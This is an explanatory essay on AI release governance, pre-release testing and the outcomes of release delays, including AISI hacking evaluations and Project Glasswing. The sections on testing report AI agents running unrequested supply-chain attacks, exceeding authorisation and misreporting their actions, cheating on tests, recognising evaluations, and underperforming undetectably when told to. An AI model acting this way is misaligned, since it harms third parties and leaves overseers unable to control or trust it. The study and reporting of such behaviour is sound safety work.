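Compliance costs lend some support to the complaint that large companies are writing rules to suit themselves. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 4% for one earning $500 million. Exempting small developers, as California does and Anthropic proposed in June, protects most start-ups, but it doesn't help a company just outgrowing the exemption, which may be the one that would have challenged the leaders.

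Brivael Le Pogam, who warned about incumbents in response to Amodei's essay, also objected that Amodei explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's call for a defined procedure partly answers this objection. But a regulator who is blamed for disasters and not credited for useful models would still have the same reasons as the FDA to wait too long.

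Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, had the opposite worry, that regulators who judge models one at a time will end up approving dangerous ones. They argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a future model will be, so companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have similar fears but go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

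Outsiders also have trouble checking whether companies do what they say. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the training run it says it delayed, or will see the training begin. The essay accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. There is no similar evidence for the 14-day wait. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the wait, and an experiment on how to monitor a model could easily also show how to improve it.

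OpenAI's perplexity figures have the same problem, because they come from the company's own code and nobody else can reproduce them. Evaluators inside the companies could check all of this if they can see the records and publish what they find. METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, but Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

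A law would make checking easier, but the United States may not have one for some time. The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, agreed with much of Amodei's essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, in October, and that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei says he will make a strong law one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill.

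## Controlled tests: what a release committee can learn before release

A rule that restricts models above some level of danger is useful only if someone can tell which models are above it, so developers and government institutes test models before release. Testers can repeat a test and change one condition at a time, which they can't do with a historical case. But each test covers one version of a model under one set of conditions, and a release committee has to decide about conditions nobody has tested.

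### Helping people do harm

To measure uplift, researchers need to compare people who have the technology with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a working laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

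The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a harmless one. They got no written procedures and had to pick their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

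Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but that alone does not show that the models were safe.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 1,000 similar novices attempted the tasks, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone, based on the trial's rate. With AI, the interval allows for anywhere between 16 and 170 successes. The trial is therefore good evidence against a tenfold increase, but it can't rule out a doubling. If a hundred extra successes would be unacceptable, the committee would need more evidence.

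The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the low rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. So even if the models had nearly doubled the success rate, the most likely result would have been "no significant difference". Raising the chance of detection to 80% would take more than 300 people in each group.

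Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

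The true danger could be lower than these figures suggest, because the trial supplied a laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find, and it didn't require anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. It could also be higher, since the models were from mid-2025 and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist would also be better than a novice at spotting a model's mistakes, and might gain more from using one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

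A committee would learn more from a trial that used its own model and people at the skill level it is worried about. But a trial like this one takes eight weeks, not counting recruitment, and Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to paying users after 13 days. A developer who wants the results before release has to start the trial on an earlier version or accept a longer delay.

### Attacks without human help

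Hacking tests are quicker, because the model can work alone on a simulated network and software can check whether it succeeded. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

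AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports, while GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. (AISI had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.)

Ten attempts aren't enough to rank these models. If a model succeeds 3 times in 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even so, three successes are enough to show a committee that the model can carry out the attack. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

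That calculation assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had given it access.

AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had solved it.

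| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals. The Zero Energy counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so cost would deter few criminals.

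Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI. AISI had turned off one Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

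AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). To judge the public version, a committee also needs to know how often skilled people get past its safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that had got past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

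AISI published its result about two weeks after the general release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The test may have informed OpenAI's decision, but hospitals and banks that wanted to prepare learned of it only after the release.

### Going beyond instructions

A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. AISI designed a test around such incidents. It gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and everyone on it. AISI watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts harmful code into software that other people rely on.

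GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never completed one, though Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. Astra often sent a request for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval.

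The attack rate depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives an earlier AISI figure of 60 attacks in 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions can therefore greatly reduce attacks, but a developer can't count on every customer to write them.

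By contrast, Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff and had both models redo the last part of each in a simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol, meaning actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Astra did more than four times worse than Sol in AISI's test and about twice as well in the test of ordinary coding. Both results could be right, because ordinary coding rarely gives a model a reason to attack strangers. Astra may also have completed more attacks in AISI's test partly because it was a better hacker. On this evidence, a committee could reasonably release Astra for ordinary coding but not for unsupervised security work with internet access. It should still expect some trouble from the coding, since 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is about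 630 per million.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, fell short in staying within what the user had authorised and in telling the user accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. These changes may be connected, because a model that persists when it meets an obstacle may also treat a rule as an obstacle to get past. A committee that looked only at how many tasks the model finished would have counted its greater persistence as an improvement.

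### Altered weights

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained a version of it to be dangerous, which gives some idea of what others could make from the published weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares that version with other models in biology and hacking.

The altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have been slightly better at biology, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

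The comparison with o3 helps show how dangerous the altered model was in absolute terms, and the comparison with other open models its marginal risk. A company needs both comparisons because small marginal risks can add up over many releases.

The study's main weakness is that OpenAI's researchers had limited time, while outsiders can keep altering the model for years with better methods and tools. The altered version therefore shows the least that others could achieve. In biology, the difficulty of laboratory work may partly offset outsiders' advantage, since the models in the novice trial scored well on written tests but gave only modest help in the laboratory. A result just below a threshold would be a poor basis for publishing weights, so a committee should ask for a wide margin.

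Some developers try to make a model safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked in open-weight models of proteins, but that further training could undo it. A committee should therefore test such a model after someone has tried to restore what the developer left out.

### Gains after the test

A hosted model can also become more dangerous after testing. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the network's ordinary office computers, so a committee could not have concluded from the failure that industrial equipment was safe. The newer version soon completed the network.

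Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. AISI limits each of its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it always solved all six. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

A time limit can mislead in the same way. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took more than 42 hours, so a committee that stopped every run after a day would have recorded at least half of them as failures. Better software around the model, or a person guiding it, could also improve the results. AISI therefore describes its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

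Approval should therefore cover only the version, tools and budget tested, and the developer should repeat the tests when any of these changes. The developer should also base the test budget on what a serious attacker could afford, which may be far more than a typical customer spends. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At that rate the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a year-old test is a poor guide to what an updated model can do.

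A developer can't recall published weights if a later test finds a danger, so before publishing them it has to allow for improvements that nobody has made yet. A test result that justifies offering a model as a hosted service may therefore be too weak to justify publishing its weights.

Tests can also overstate ability, because a model may seem to solve a hard problem when it has exploited a flaw in the test. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Somebody should therefore check how a model achieved a success before counting it. The committee should still consider the runs in which the model cheated, since they are evidence that it will break rules to reach a goal.

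### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it realises it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra over three days. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. In one exercise, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because Astra so often recognised the tests and there was so little time to examine it.

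Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. In 1,000 test runs, a committee should see about ten failures if the model recognises none of them, and about five if it recognises half. If it recognises 99% of them, only ten runs can reveal a failure, and there is a 90% chance that the committee will see none.

OpenAI tried to allow for this in its coding simulation by leaving out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also showed another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated record 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. These checks make the comparison more believable, but they can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

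Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's exercise was a simulation, and it may have attacked partly because it thought no one would be hurt. If it attacks only when that belief is correct, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about real use. But models from other developers have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it. AISI also had an incident during tests that could reach the real internet, when agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

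The problem may extend to tests of ability. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing. These results show no sign that it does this without being told to. Still, if a model scores far below what its other abilities would suggest, the committee should find out why before treating the low score as good news.

Because of these problems, a low rate of misbehaviour in tests shouldn't replace controls that would still work if the model misbehaved. A developer can limit which systems the model can reach, start with a few customers, and compare its behaviour in real use with its behaviour in the tests. OpenAI monitors everything Astra does with tools for customers, partly for this reason. But it found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, so the developer may need to restrict what the model can do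 rather than rely on detecting misbehaviour afterwards. Someone running downloaded weights can switch off any of these controls, so a committee deciding whether to publish them should rely very little on good behaviour in a test that the model may have recognised.

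## Outcomes: what the waiting periods achieved and cost

Developers who don't fully trust their tests often delay releasing a model, hoping that others will use the time to prepare. Several AI delays are now old enough to check whether anyone did. The developer's release dates are a poor measure of how long a delay lasted, because the time to prepare ends as soon as the people the developer wanted to keep the model from can get something about as good.

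| Model | The developer's own wait | What ended the head start | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 9 months | Two students published a copy in August 2019 | 6 months |
| DALL-E 2 | Nearly 6 months | Stability AI published Stable Diffusion in August 2022 | 4½ months |
| LLaMA | No planned end | Somebody leaked the weights in March 2023 | 1 week |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2 months, until a public version with safeguards | Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 | Nearly 5 months |

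### GPT-2

OpenAI expected others to reproduce GPT-2. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announced that he had trained his own version and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His version was later found to be weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published a model of the same size, which they said anyone could train for about $50,000. OpenAI withheld its own weights for another eleven weeks.

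In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Misuse could still have gone unnoticed, because GPT-2's text carries no label and OpenAI could search only the places it knew about. If ten groups had used the model for propaganda and OpenAI had a one-in-ten chance of noticing each, it would have had a 35% chance (0.9^10) of noticing none of them.

Max Weiss, a Harvard student, showed how easily such use could go unnoticed. In October 2019, before the full model's release, he used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for poor people's health care. He submitted them to a federal website, where they made up more than half of the total, then told officials what he had done and withdrew them. When he tested whether people could tell the generated comments from real ones, they did no better than chance.

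The period after the full release provides better evidence, because anyone could then use the model. No large propaganda campaign using GPT-2 is publicly known. The most likely explanation is that the model was less useful to propagandists than OpenAI had feared, in which case the nine-month delay prevented very little harm. The delay also did little harm itself, mainly slowing academics who had to study smaller versions until the students published theirs.

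### Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list when Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights on 22 August 2022. OpenAI had spent the time improving its filters, but these applied only to its own service. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could switch off. The weights had also leaked before the release, and within days of the leak people were using the model to make pornographic pictures of celebrities.

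More serious abuse followed. In autumn 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders favoured openly available models, which they could run unmonitored on their own computers.

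OpenAI probably postponed some of this abuse by withholding DALL-E 2's weights, since publishing them in April 2022 would have given offenders a good open model four and a half months sooner. Once another company was willing to publish, OpenAI could only postpone the abuse. The waiting list delayed access for a million or more people and hurt OpenAI, because those people could go to a competitor.

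Meta's limits on access to LLaMA, its family of language models, lasted a much shorter time. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. A week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta couldn't supervise the people who had copies, so any one of them could make the weights public.

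Within weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops, and a Stanford group had turned one into a chatbot for less than $600. There is little public evidence that the leak caused serious harm, although misuse at home leaves few traces. Companies that respected the licence had to wait until Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use in July, four and a half months after those willing to ignore it had started using LLaMA.

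Unauthorised users reportedly also gained access to Mythos Preview around its launch in April 2026. Unlike Meta, Anthropic had kept the weights on its own servers, so it could revoke their access without leaving them a working copy of the model.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

Project Glasswing left the best record of what people did during a delay. The partners who controlled their own software acted quickly. Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of their 10,000 serious flaws the partners had fixed.

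Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 (62%) were that serious. If the same share of the rest were confirmed, the total would be nearly 3,900. Anthropic had reported 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75.

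Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, but the patches came slowly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger in early September, with 2,096 reports waiting. By 2 November the number of fixes had risen to only 217, according to Garrity's later article for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the number of reports waiting by then at 4,866.

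Garrity calls this "a staggering failure", but the project almost certainly fixed more than 217 flaws. The ledger leaves out flaws in the partners' own code, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 in one version of Firefox. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally. Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number in the ledger, and maintainers usually have a patch ready when they publish an entry. Even so, a few hundred fixes is a small number compared with thousands of reports.

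Attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that the discoveries weren't very dangerous. It could also mean that the project succeeded, because its aim was to patch flaws before attackers used them. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to compare these flaws with equally serious ones that had stayed unpatched.

In a short post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security expert Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic published too little for outsiders to check. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's tests don't settle this, because they measured how well models carry out long attacks, not how well they find flaws. If Mythos is no better, most defenders could have started work with models already on sale.

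Anthropic reported in May that companies had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any customer could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on who owned the software than on which model found the flaw.

### Why the patches were slow

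Anthropic's first bottleneck was confirming that the flaws were real. Poireault reports that by 8 October it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, or roughly 1,000 a month since the launch. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years.

Anthropic responded by sending nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk, and by releasing a scanner that maintainers can run themselves. This gets the information out faster but leaves the checking to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, found that 19 of the first 34 reports he looked at weren't security flaws and six were minor. He had not finished assessing the other nine. If the average report takes half a day to check, the 4,866 waiting in November would take one person more than ten years.

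A survey in Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* found that 11 of 23 critical open-source projects had only one or two maintainers. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security messages a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

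Those duplicates are also evidence about the length of the head start. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its own findings as duplicates, so other people could find some of the flaws too, possibly including criminals with similar tools.

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average covered only flaws already patched, so it left out slower ones that were still unpatched. The 52-day average from Google's Project Zero is probably a better guide for large companies. Neither figure includes the time users take to install the update.

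### How soon others caught up

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company was withholding the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai tested the model with vetted security partners during this time, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and then published the weights. The delay, like the 13-day wait for Gemini 4 Argon, was too short for most repairs.

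On 29 September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues conceded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial reason to warn about open ones. But they also cite the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

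Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On another test of attack-building, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero on the same measures.

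Anthropic's newer models were still ahead. Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an outside test by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

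Tom's Hardware also objects that GLM-5.3 is expensive to run. The chips it needs cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, but only about $30 an hour to rent. The expense would discourage a casual user more than an organised gang.

General estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones are similar to the gap in the Mythos case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the gap at about four months in 2026. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, then reported in July that it had narrowed to four to seven months. AISI's four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its seven-month figure is less certain because it comes from a handful of simulated networks without active defenders.

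The gap also varies by model and skill. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in overall ability. In July, CAISI found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3, also from July, was still significantly behind the newest closed models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A single strong open model is enough to end a company's head start, so a company planning a delay can't rely on how far behind the average rival is.

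### Comparing the head start with the repairs

Glasswing's first partners had about 20 weeks between the launch in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In that time, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws and sent the repairs to Firefox users. A typical large vendor, which takes 52 days to finish a patch, could also finish one before the release if someone had found, checked and reported the flaw by early July.

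The roughly 150 organisations that joined in June had only about 12 weeks, slightly less than Project Zero's normal deadline for a single flaw. Reports of most of the open-source flaws did not reach a maintainer in time. Under the formula for a defender-first window, if attackers need about four months on average to find a substitute, even defenders who need five months have slightly less than a 50% chance of finishing first.

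Starting the window earlier would have helped. Anthropic had the model in February but gave it to partners in April, so defenders lost up to two months of working time. Anthropic may have needed some of that time for tests and contracts. A developer could do much of this preparation before training ends by choosing partners, signing agreements and hiring people to check reports.

### Who paid for the delay

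Amodei, defending Anthropic against a critic in October, listed holding back Mythos-class models from February to June among the decisions that had put the company at a disadvantage. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If its lead over open-weight rivals was four to seven months, the four-month delay amounted to more than half of it. Anthropic also gained publicity and paying partners from the arrangement, so its net loss was smaller than that suggests.

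Ordinary customers lost four months of access to a model that was also very good at programming. Nobody has published an estimate of this loss. It could be larger than Anthropic's, for the same reason that patients gained more from the medical test than its maker did.

Organisations outside the project had to defend their own software with weaker models, and their engineers couldn't learn to work with Mythos Preview before attackers had a model like it. The project also took up the time of open-source maintainers, many of whom had never asked to take part.

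### Did restriction mostly delay the honest?

The argument against restriction is that capable attackers have other options, since they already had GLM-5.2 in June and could use GLM-5.3 by September. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. A small hospital or a volunteer maintainer may need months to make use of a new model even when it is free, so holding it back takes away preparation time that they can't recover. On this view, Glasswing gave a few large companies a head start, while most defenders started at about the same time as the attackers.

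One reply is that attackers would have caught up sooner if Anthropic had released the model openly in February. Graphistry suspected that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios. But if rivals catch up partly by training on a model's answers (distillation), limiting access to that model also delays its substitutes. Lag estimates based on models that were on sale would then underestimate how long a restricted model stays ahead.

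The repairs also support restriction. A fix by one Mozilla engineer can protect people who have never heard of Glasswing, and it keeps working after every criminal has a similar model. An open release in February would have given attackers the same tool before anyone had repaired anything. Even a short delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to repair the software that the most people depend on.

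The evidence for restriction is stronger for companies that can repair and update their own products than for open-source projects. Another six months of exclusivity would have done little for curl or OpenSSL without more people to check reports and write patches. It might have done harm if flaws Anthropic had found waited in a queue while someone else discovered them.

Better measurements could settle much of the disagreement. The most useful would be the share of serious flaws that users had fixed on their machines by the end of August, weighted by how many people each flaw exposed. Simply counting patches would treat a repair to an obscure library as equal to a repair to a browser. Investigators could also check how many break-ins since September used flaws that Glasswing had found but nobody had patched. Many such cases would show that the waiting period ended too soon or that the repairs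 went too slowly. Almost none would mean that either the repairs had covered the flaws that mattered or attackers weren't looking for the rest.

Whether to keep a model under permanent control may depend more on the number of opportunists than on how fast skilled attackers catch up. In the simulations in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, permanent control was the best policy in only 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The share changed much less between the slowest skilled attackers and the fastest, falling from 25.3% to 12.9%. These percentages depend on assumed values, but they are a reason to study who has used GLM-5.3 for crime and whether those people could have attacked anyone without it.

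Researchers could measure how much exclusion from Mythos Preview harmed organisations by comparing the 150 partners Anthropic added in June with similar organisations that applied and didn't get in. They could compare how quickly each group patched its systems and how often attackers broke in after August. Anthropic probably chose organisations that were already better prepared, so the comparison would need to account for earlier security records. If the excluded organisations patched just as quickly with public models, the restriction did them little harm.
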